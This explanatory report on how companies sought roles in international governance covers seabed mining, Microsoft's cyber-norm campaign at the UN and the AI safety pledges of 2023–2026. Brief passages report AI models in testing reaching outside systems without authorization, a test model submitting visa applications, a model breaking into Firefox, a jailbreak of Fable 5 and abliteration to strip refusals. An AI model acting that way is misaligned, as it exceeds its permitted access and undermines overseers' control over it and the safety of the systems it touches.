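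Many members think the ban on unilateral mining binds even non-members. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues more narrowly that duties to prevent pollution and assess it in advance bind the United States as customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. On this view, state responsibility still applies outside the Authority's system and is concentrated on the country that issues the license. Enforcing it would be difficult because the Seabed Disputes Chamber has no jurisdiction over a state that never joined the convention.

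The company's structure also helped it pursue the American permit without giving up its place in the international system, because one subsidiary, NORI, signed the contract with the Authority and another, TMC USA, applied to NOAA. In March 2026 the Council was still arguing over whether future mining contracts should require statements of liability from parent companies. An agreement on AI could prevent companies from splitting their commitments this way by requiring the parent to sign for the whole group and treating a forbidden training run by any affiliate as a breach.

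Such a clause would not help much if the United States stayed out of the agreement, because OpenAI and Anthropic are already American and would not have to create a route through the United States, as The Metals Company did. Other governments would then have to rely on what the companies need from abroad, such as chips made in Taiwan, much as opponents of seabed mining now look to the Netherlands to stop Allseas.

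## Technology companies and rules for state conduct in cyberspace

Technology companies have asked to help write and enforce rules for governments, which is less usual than asking governments for permission to work on the seabed, as mining companies did. Since 2017, Microsoft and other companies have pressed states to stop hacking civilians and have offered to help protect the victims and expose the attackers. But no state sponsored the companies, and a single government could exclude them from talks at the UN.

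### Why companies claimed a role

At a security conference in San Francisco, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that cyberspace differs from land, sea and air because private companies build and run it (Smith 2017, *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention*). The targets of an attack, from undersea cables to phones, are mostly private property. When one state hacks another, company employees are usually the first to respond.

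Companies also hold much of the evidence about who carries out cyberattacks. In 2013 the American security firm Mandiant published a report tying years of thefts to a unit of the Chinese army, more than a year before American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. Specialists call identifying the attacker "attribution", which is distinct from applying the legal rules of the same name.

Besides naming attackers, Microsoft had seized internet domains from one group. Its analysts traced an attack to the group, which was linked to a government that Smith did not name. The group had registered domains under names that included Microsoft's trademarks. Microsoft's engineers found the domains, and a federal court in the United States, the company's home state, gave it the authority to seize them. The court appointed an official to speed up Microsoft's requests, and the company took down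 60 domains in 49 countries.

### The Digital Geneva Convention

Smith wanted a treaty to protect civilians from state hacking in peacetime, modeled on the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects them in wartime. Governments would promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and not to steal intellectual property. If they found a flaw in a product, they would have to report it to the manufacturer rather than stockpile, sell or exploit it.

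An independent organization would investigate attacks and publish the evidence against the state responsible. Its experts would come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Smith compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The companies would act as a "neutral Digital Switzerland", defending customers everywhere and refusing to help attack any of them.

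Smith also compared the companies' role to that of the Red Cross. The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under Swiss law, yet the Geneva Conventions give it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war. The committee sells nothing to the armies that hold those prisoners, whereas Microsoft sells to governments around the world. Smith's treaty would have required those governments to tell Microsoft about flaws in its products.

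In April 2017 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a declaration of voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace, which Microsoft's Brad Smith welcomed as a sign of growing consensus. That June a UN group of government experts broke up without agreeing on how international law applies to hacking. Smith took Microsoft's proposal for a binding treaty to the UN in Geneva in November, according to the Graduate Institute's *Brad Smith* (2017), but no government put forward such a treaty. The United States, where Microsoft is based, preferred voluntary norms to the binding rules the company sought, as did its allies. Russia had long wanted a binding treaty, but on terms that states alone would set.

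### The Tech Accord and the Paris Call

A law journal comment, *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, predicted that the "Digital Switzerland" was the part of Microsoft's proposal most likely to succeed, because companies can adopt standards for themselves faster than governments can agree on a treaty. In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco and Dell, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. Shaikh noted that Apple, Google and Amazon had not signed. The group later grew to more than 150 companies.

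The signatories promised to protect all customers whatever the motive for an attack, to help users and developers improve their own security, and to work together. They also promised not to help governments "launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises" (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, *Signing pledge to fight cyberattacks, 34 leading companies promise equal protection*). This promise was narrower than Smith's proposal a year earlier to give no help with offensive action anywhere. A company could work on an attack against a terrorist group or a foreign army and still say it had kept the promise. The accord was voluntary, and nobody outside the group could enforce it.

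In November 2018, governments and companies endorsed the same text on a large scale for the first time, when President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. (A Paris Call of 2026 deals with AI.) The 2018 call had nine principles, on matters such as protecting elections and critical infrastructure. Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018) counts 370 signatories at the launch, including 51 governments. All 28 members of the European Union and 27 of NATO's 29 members signed. The United States joined in November 2021, three years after Microsoft. Paris Call's *For trust and security in cyberspace* (2018) lists 81 states and 706 companies as supporters, but the states do not include Russia or China.

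The Paris Call came closer to treating companies and states equally than anything the UN has offered, and its principles covered the conduct of both. One principle opposes private "hack back", in which the victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's computers. But equality was easy to grant because signing created no legal duties. A supporter that broke a principle faced no inspection and no claim from other supporters.

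### How the UN's working group chose its guests

The UN has discussed state hacking since 1998, at first mainly in small groups of government experts. One of these groups agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015. For example, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use its territory for attacks. From 2021 to 2025, the discussions took place in an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join and which decided everything by consensus.

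Before the working group's first meeting, more than 150 governments and organizations asked for clear rules on admitting outsiders, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*. Forty-four were governments. The group settled the question only in April 2022, on terms set out in a letter from its chair. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, cites that letter as the basis for admission. Nonprofit organizations with consultative status at the UN could register. Anyone else, including companies, could attend only if no member state objected.

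The first round of applications went badly for the companies. CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns* reports that 54 of 86 applicants were accredited. States blocked Microsoft, the World Economic Forum and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of teams that respond to cyberattacks. They also blocked the Russian security company Kaspersky and two Russian academic institutes, so the objections evidently came from both sides of the war in Ukraine. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord received its rejection on June 30, 2022, less than a month before the next session. Its *Industry Perspective Rejected* complained that states were judging applicants by their affiliations and location.

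Excluded companies could still work through friendly governments. Microsoft, the Czech government and the CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss organization that helps victims of attacks, spent more than a year on a guide to applying the UN norms to hospitals. They presented the guide on the margins of a session that the institute could not fully take part in, because a state had vetoed its participation too. Microsoft also helps fund the security and technology program of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which studied the working group and advises its members. Microsoft's money and expertise gave it some access that a veto could not remove, but it had no right to that access.

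Even groups that were admitted could not count on every state hearing them. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), a British digital rights organization, some states chose not to attend the sessions set aside for outsiders.

### The permanent mechanism

In 2025 the working group agreed to replace itself with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which first met in March 2026. Under its rules, which UNODA reproduces, outsiders have a "strictly consultative" role, so businesses can take part only as consulted experts, and only if no state objects. Accredited organizations may attend the main sessions, speak at a dedicated session and submit papers, but they must stay "apolitical", and only states may negotiate and make decisions.

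A state that objects to an applicant must tell the chair, who informs the other members, but it does not have to give reasons. The chair then has up to three months to persuade it to withdraw the objection. Canada and Chile had proposed a majority vote as a last resort, an option that the think tank interface's *Position Statement* also discussed. The final rules instead require consensus to override an objection, so the objecting state can also block the override.

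The new procedure produced more vetoes than the old one. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, count 50 blocked applicants out of 92 and attribute 43 of the objections to Russia. Both authors belong to organizations on the list, but several delegations gave the same figures. Microsoft and the Tech Accord signed a protest, the *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which Global Partners Digital published three days before the first full session.

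At that session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Russia's delegate said it had rejected the organizations because they practiced "unfounded political attribution of computer attacks" or spread propaganda. Poland replied that this was plainly untrue of the university research center it had hoped to bring. Where the charge of attributing attacks was accurate, however, it concerned the service that Smith had offered in 2017. A company that publishes evidence against a government gives that government a reason to keep it out, and under these rules the government can do so without anyone else's agreement.

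The European Union also used the veto, but only once. Estonia objected on its behalf to Positive Technologies, a Russian security company under EU sanctions, and published the reasons. The company holds a license administered by the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which is also one of its clients. *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, adds that Russia's security services hire private companies to find software flaws and develop malware. The EU's evidence was much more specific than Russia's, but both objections rested on the view that a security company may serve one side's interests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a Digital Switzerland.

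The American delegate said that the United States had not objected to anyone. The delegate also said that private Western companies, not governments, had created cyberspace. That argument is close to Bremmer's thesis about digital sovereignty, and it was unlikely to reassure governments that already saw those companies as instruments of American power.

Fourteen accredited organizations asked to speak at the session for outsiders on July 22, and each got four minutes. One was a company, Italy's IMQ Intuity, which described what it had learned from simulated attacks. FIRST and one of the Russian institutes, both blocked in 2022, attended this time. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) also represents business at the UN on a more permanent basis, and has been an observer at the General Assembly since 2016. ICC's *A seat for business at the UN General Assembly* describes it as the only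 private-sector organization with that status. As with employers at the International Labour Organization, the seat belongs to an association and not to any one company.

States still disagree about whether a veto also excludes a company from the Global Mechanism's two thematic groups, which do detailed work and are due to meet for the first time on December 7–11, 2026. Canada, Britain and others say these meetings are informal, so anyone may take part. China and Iran say the plenary's admission rules apply there too, and Iran wants the technical experts who brief the groups to come only from accredited organizations. If Iran's view prevails, a single veto will keep a company out of the technical discussions where its knowledge is most useful.

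An AI settlement with the same admission rule would have the same weakness. If a cloud company reported signs of a forbidden training run in a member state, that state could bar the company from the next meeting. Drafters could prevent this by naming the companies in the agreement or by requiring a majority vote to exclude one.

### The cybercrime convention

Companies had better access to the negotiations on the UN Convention against Cybercrime, where Microsoft and the Tech Accord attended and could speak, but they still did not get most of what they argued for. The treaty, which Russia proposed, requires states to outlaw certain computer-related acts and to help one another collect electronic evidence.

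The companies objected mainly to two parts of the draft. States would have to share electronic evidence on any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even one committed without a computer. The companies feared secret demands for their customers' data from governments that punish dissent as a serious crime. They also wanted protection for security researchers, who look for flaws by breaking into systems and might be prosecuted for illegal access.

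Negotiators agreed on the text in August 2024, and the Tech Accord urged governments not to sign it. The General Assembly nonetheless adopted the convention without a vote that December. More than 60 states and the European Union signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

An article on preventing crime encourages states to recognize the researchers' work as far as national law permits. A state may also limit the offense of illegal access to people with dishonest intent, but it does not have to. Iran tried to have several human rights safeguards deleted by vote, but failed. The companies had argued for such safeguards, but so had many governments and human rights groups, and only the governments could vote. The companies got very little that those governments did not also want.

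### Whether the companies changed anything

Microsoft published proposed norms in December 2014, seven months before the UN experts agreed on theirs. Both lists cover supply-chain tampering and the reporting of software flaws. The overlap may reflect Microsoft's influence, but governments had their own reasons to worry about both problems, and the experts negotiated in private. Industry specialists could also influence the talks less visibly, by taking part as individuals. FIRST told the July 2026 session that its members had done this in the expert process since 2012.

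Researchers have described the companies' campaign better than they have measured its results. *Unpacking Cyber Norms*, by Louise Marie Hurel and Luisa Cruz Lobato (2018), analyzes Microsoft as a "norm entrepreneur", someone who tries to persuade others to adopt a new standard of behavior. That explains the speeches and coalitions, but not whether the campaign succeeded. The fullest study of the later talks, Dominioni and Persi Paoli's *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (2026), draws on 3,210 statements by states but covers outside contributions only in part, so it cannot show how many of the states' ideas began with companies.

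States did not meet the demand for binding rules. After five years, they reaffirmed the voluntary norms they already had and remained divided over whether to add new ones or negotiate a treaty. The working group's most practical product was a directory of officials whom governments can contact during an incident. States did not create an international body to name attackers.

There is also little sign that governments are hacking less. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which rates the state of international cybersecurity on its own "thermometer", put it at 95 degrees Celsius and said conditions were still deteriorating (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2026). In August 2026 it warned that offensive operations and private retaliation were becoming normal.

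The clearest case of restraint came from a September 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The United States had threatened sanctions beforehand. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen, although the decline began in 2014, before the agreement. American officials later accused China of breaking its promise. Companies could track the intrusions but could not threaten China with sanctions, as a government could.

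### Status without duties

One objection to the companies' campaign is that they wanted a standing like that of states or the Red Cross without accepting binding duties. Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor, observes in *Digital Switzerlands* (2019) that the label implies the companies are neutral and equal to the countries that regulate them. Switzerland, however, is bound by the treaties it signs, whereas companies under Smith's proposal would adopt principles they had written themselves. Governments would sign a treaty and submit to public investigation.

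The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows why the duties matter. It locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, through a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret for its own use. Smith blamed the stockpiling of such flaws, which his treaty would have forbidden. But the flaw was in Microsoft's product, and although the company had issued a fix in March for the versions it still supported, it gave ordinary users of the older Windows XP a free one only after the attack had begun. The proposed treaty would not have required Microsoft to act sooner.

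In 2023, hackers linked to China got into the Microsoft email accounts of senior American officials. A US government review board concluded the next year that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other governments that relied on the same service had no claim against Microsoft under the Tech Accord or the Paris Call.

The companies reply that states had left a gap in the rules. The Fourth Geneva Convention applies in wartime, but state hackers were attacking civilians in peacetime. The UN's norms were voluntary, and no international body investigated breaches. They add that someone had to defend the networks until states acted, and that they were already doing so at their own expense. Smith also offered commitments in return, including providing security fixes to all users and taking no part in attacks.

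This is a good argument for consulting the companies, but a weaker one for trusting their promises. The gap existed because governments would not bind themselves, and companies' voluntary pledges did not close it. Regulators have since imposed binding duties on companies. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which takes effect in stages, requires manufacturers to fix flaws in their products for a set period and to report those that attackers are exploiting. Companies had no vote on the law and must comply with it to sell in Europe.

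AI companies could make a similar case for a seat, since they would often be the first to notice a theft of model weights or a dangerous use of their systems. In return, governments could ask for firmer commitments than principles. For example, a company that wanted to help investigate others might first have to report its own security failures and open its records to the same investigators.

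## The pledges AI companies have signed with governments, 2023–2026

Governments approached the companies about AI, whereas Microsoft and its allies had to press governments for a role in the talks on hacking. Between July 2023 and December 2026, the leading developers signed five main sets of voluntary commitments, three of them within ten weeks in late 2026. These are public pledges that no court can enforce as a treaty or statute. Only the two oldest sets have existed long enough for researchers to check whether the companies kept them.

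### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and publishing their models' abilities and limitations. The companies intended to keep these promises until laws on the same subjects took effect, but Congress passed no such law. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025.

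*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

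The study measured what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company might guard its weights well and not say so, because details of its defenses would help a thief. But an outsider cannot tell that company from one that has done nothing, and the commitments gave the government no right to inspect.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining at what point a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Four more companies joined later. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates.

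*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. This was a harder test than the pledge, since nobody in Seoul had promised to meet the standards of other industries. It is harder to excuse that most companies had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, because a promise to stop means little until the company has said when it would do so. The 12 did not include Zhipu, whose GLM 5.3 later became the published model that broke into Firefox in testing.

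Governments did not do their part either. According to TVC News, they had agreed with the companies that the Paris summit would define red lines, meaning levels of risk that would require an international response. The summit did not define any. Britain refused to sign the final declaration because it was too vague on global governance and national security, and Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

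### The lunch at Evian

On June 17, 2026, the leaders of the G7 had lunch with more than a dozen AI executives in Evian, France. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, as did Meta's chief AI officer and the heads of several smaller companies from G7 countries. The US government had just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and that order overshadowed the discussion.

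WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for an "international forum". It would set globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of AI systems' capabilities and dangers, and give countries a place to cooperate. He said companies should not be left to handle safety alone.

In *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei and Hassabis wanted a US-led coalition to shape international rules. The account comes from two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC, so its details are less certain than those of Altman's speech. The two ideas differ mainly over China, because globally accepted standards would need its agreement, while Washington could start a coalition of allies without it.

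President Macron of France pressed the United States not to keep its best AI to itself. He warned that American companies would lose value if they could switch off their customers' access, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, told the leaders that the G7 should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. That goal would suit companies like Cohere.

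The lunch produced no binding commitment. Gomez summed up the consensus as "we need something". The executives were consulted as experts, but they had access that few experts get, advising heads of government on the design of a body that would set standards for their own products.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists under its parent company, SpaceX. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently admitted that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Anthropic had reported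 four cases of unauthorized access, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Some reports describe a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the same meeting, which is almost certainly the Accord itself. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives "Joint Commitment" as the title of the signed document and quotes much of its wording. The date, the six companies and the four promises all match those of the Accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes a single document. Apparently the document was headed "Joint Commitment" and Trump published it as the "Accord".

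Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It would monitor its models during training and use, both for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry and for attempts to enter systems without permission.
2. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside would check it too.
4. An independent committee of the board would receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixed any problems.

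The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

Trump signed the Accord, but it gives the government no duties or rights. The outside auditor reports to the company's board, not to a public agency. Publicly listed companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law sets the rules for their accounts and a public body inspects the auditors. Under the Accord, the companies will work out the safety standards among themselves.

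Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and that the companies should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes his practical reason: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." If so, the government would also struggle to judge the quality of an audit. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

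Even some signatories thought the Accord insufficient. Amodei, who had been arguing for slower development, called it only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg also called it "a start". The companies acknowledged in the text that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, but they accepted no limit on how capable a model may be or how soon they may train the next one.

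Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had made the 2023 commitments. They own much of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so an auditor checking how much computing power a training run had used would depend partly on the records of companies outside the Accord.

The Accord also had no dates, but a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since supplied some. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In mid-October the task force adopted its charter, told the companies to report such incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day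 clock*). On December 3 it met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
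| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Outsiders can check these promises more easily than most of the 2023 commitments, because a company either will or won't have hired an auditor by New Year. It is less clear whether the audits will achieve much. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

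Reporters disagree about whether these deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "nonbinding". "Nonbinding" is more accurate, since nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline. A company might be in more trouble if it falsely claimed to have met one, because American consumer protection law forbids deceptive statements.

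### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on November 9, in Paris and by video. The resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, follows the format of the 2018 call on cybersecurity, in which governments and companies endorsed one text. This time, chief executives signed the declaration alongside presidents and prime ministers.

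The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four research and civil society groups, including SaferAI, represented by Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote the study in which the safety frameworks scored poorly.

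The list was open to new names and changed almost at once. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but drops Sakana AI. The official copies also differ in wording. In the Canadian copy, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". Diplomats drafting a treaty would have settled on one authentic text before anyone signed, since a later dispute might depend on whether the text included that word.

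The United States, China, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. France had not joined an earlier appeal, on September 21, in which leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The Paris Call nevertheless cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the same appeal, among the work it builds on.

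States and companies signed the same document but took on different duties. Some of its promises apply to all signatories, and others apply only to "policy makers" or to developers.

| Subject | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Build a common framework for evaluating models and managing risks; publish findings that are not sensitive | The same |
| Safety standards | Ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognize | The same |
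| Damage | Recognize the need for laws that clarify who is responsible | No separate promise |
| Disclosure | No separate promise | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Outside evaluators | No separate promise | Support their work where "appropriate and proportionate" |
| Shutdown | No separate promise | Install ways to shut down models within their control, including during training |
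| Incidents | Recognize the value of better reporting; explore whether a new mechanism would help | The same |
| Whistleblowers | Offer confidential channels, with no retaliation | Recognize the importance of reporting lines that protect their researchers |

The companies' promises are more concrete than the governments'. The companies commit to disclose risks and to be able to switch off their models. The governments' only firm separate promise is to offer channels for whistleblowers. They only recognize a need to act on damage, the issue that would require political effort from governments and money from companies.

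The shared promise on safety standards is hard to apply because it doesn't specify which country's standards count. Companies and governments commit to "strict compliance" with standards set by competent national authorities. OpenAI might owe compliance to the United States, where it is based, or to every signatory where it has customers. If the promise covers only US standards, OpenAI would have few federal standards to meet, because the federal government has left safety standards for frontier models largely to the companies.

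The phrase "within their control" narrows the shutdown promise considerably. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish the weights of some of their models, and they cannot switch off copies that other people are running. The developers also acknowledge the risk of abliteration, a technique for editing a published model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but do not promise to address it.

The larger weakness is that most of the companies come from countries that did not sign the Paris Call. Of the nine companies on the Dutch list, only Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France) and Synthesia (Britain) come from a country that did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face are American, Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a government answers for its companies because it has joined the treaty itself. Some companies joined the Paris Call without their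 governments, and some of the governments that joined have no frontier company. If Anthropic failed to disclose a risk, Norway could complain to Anthropic but could not invoke any promise by the US government.

CeSIA, a French group that works on AI safety, says the declaration lacks teeth. The text supports that criticism, since it includes no deadline, inspections or penalty. As Stanciuc notes, the signatories also set no shared limits on risk, the task governments had left unfinished at the Paris summit of February 2025. The signatories would presumably reply that they claimed only to be laying "foundations" for safe adoption. Even without sanctions, the declaration could prove useful if the signatories build the public repository of test results they agreed to create, though they set no date for it. Governments without their own laboratories could then use it to compare models.

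The Paris Call gives companies the highest formal standing they have had in any AI agreement with states, but very little legal standing. It does not entitle a company that signed it to demand that France protect the company's whistleblowers, or entitle France to demand that the company let in an evaluator.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest of the five pledges began when King Charles III invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House, in Scotland. Two months of negotiation followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed it.

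LaCasse reports that the ten principles commit developers to building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keeping humans in control of them. Other principles concern the environment, fairness, prudence and human dignity. It is unclear whether the principles are binding. They have no known deadline or penalty, and goals such as dignity are so broad that it is hard to see how a court could apply them. The event at Buckingham Palace does not make them a promise to the British government, because the king acts on the advice of ministers in affairs of state. Charles said the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but had also shown a willingness to listen.

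Some companies that signed the Principles had signed only one of the two earlier agreements. Google and Nvidia had signed only the Accord, and Microsoft only the Paris Call. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three. Meta signed the Accord but not the Paris Call, and LaCasse does not name it among the companies that signed the Principles.

The companies have made different pledges, though some of these gaps may exist because a company was not invited to sign rather than because it refused. Google has promised the White House outside audits but has not joined the promise in Paris to install shutdown mechanisms. Microsoft has promised shutdown mechanisms but not the board committee. A government that wanted to base a settlement on these pledges would first have to establish what each company had promised and to whom.

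### Agreements among states alone

Governments have also dealt with one another on AI without companies as signatories. In September the United States and China turned to a hotline for AI incidents. Washington and Moscow set up a similar line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so their leaders could explain themselves quickly in an emergency. Each government could learn from its own officers what had happened to its missiles.

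The first people to know about an AI incident will often work for a company. Suppose the Anthropic test model had submitted its applications to a Chinese consulate. Before an American official could tell Beijing that it was an accident, someone at Anthropic would have had to notice, work out what the model was doing and call the U.S. government. For the hotline to work, companies would have to report incidents quickly and keep staff on call who could explain a model's behavior. There would also have to be a way to stop the model, because an apology alone would not reassure the other government.

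The Super Intelligence Force's instruction to report incidents could supply the first of these on the American side. A company may still hesitate to report, because its report might reach a rival power, along with hints about how its models work, and might later appear in a lawsuit. Managers can also fail to act on what their own staff tell them. On the day of the Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Governments therefore have a practical reason to keep the Paris promise on whistleblowers, since a hotline can't relay warnings that stay inside a company.

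Reports from companies would also make it harder for a government to claim due diligence, because a government that knew of a dangerous model and did nothing could hardly say it had taken reasonable care.

Britain plans to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. After the meeting in Paris, the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to a statement from the Prime Minister's Office.

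The G20 is a better venue than the Paris meeting in one respect, because the United States and China are both members. But its leaders normally issue declarations and work by consensus, so either country could insist on weaker wording. Companies would also have to carry out nearly everything on Burnham's list. Independent checks would require a company to let evaluators test unreleased models, including any it might be using internally to build the next one. The company would probably also have to lend evaluators computing power and allow them to report to someone other than its own board. Disclosure would require companies to describe incidents in a common format, because otherwise governments would be comparing figures that measured different things. Human oversight would at a minimum require the shutdown mechanisms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised in Paris.

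Britain cannot impose these duties on the leading developers by itself. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain may be asking other governments to bind their companies before it has passed a law to bind its own. The United States could sign the Compact and cite the Accord as its way of carrying it out. If one of the six companies then skipped its audit, another G20 government could raise the matter with Washington, but Washington could hold the company only to a moral obligation.

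## The June 2026 order to Anthropic and how far governments control their AI companies

In June 2026, the US government decided that foreigners should not use two of Anthropic's AI models. It sent the company an order on a Friday afternoon, and by that night Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer in the world. The Pentagon had less success in February, when it threatened Anthropic over a contract term and the company still refused.

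### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The two are versions of much the same system, as Chow (2026) explains in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards restricting its answers about hacking, biology and chemistry, and gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. On June 10, someone posted on X what they said was a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way around its safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.

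The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that it covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

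The government had not asked for a complete shutdown, but Anthropic ran each model as a shared service and did not know its customers' nationalities. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the company later said the order left no time to find out. Anthropic therefore cut off Americans too, though it left its older models running.

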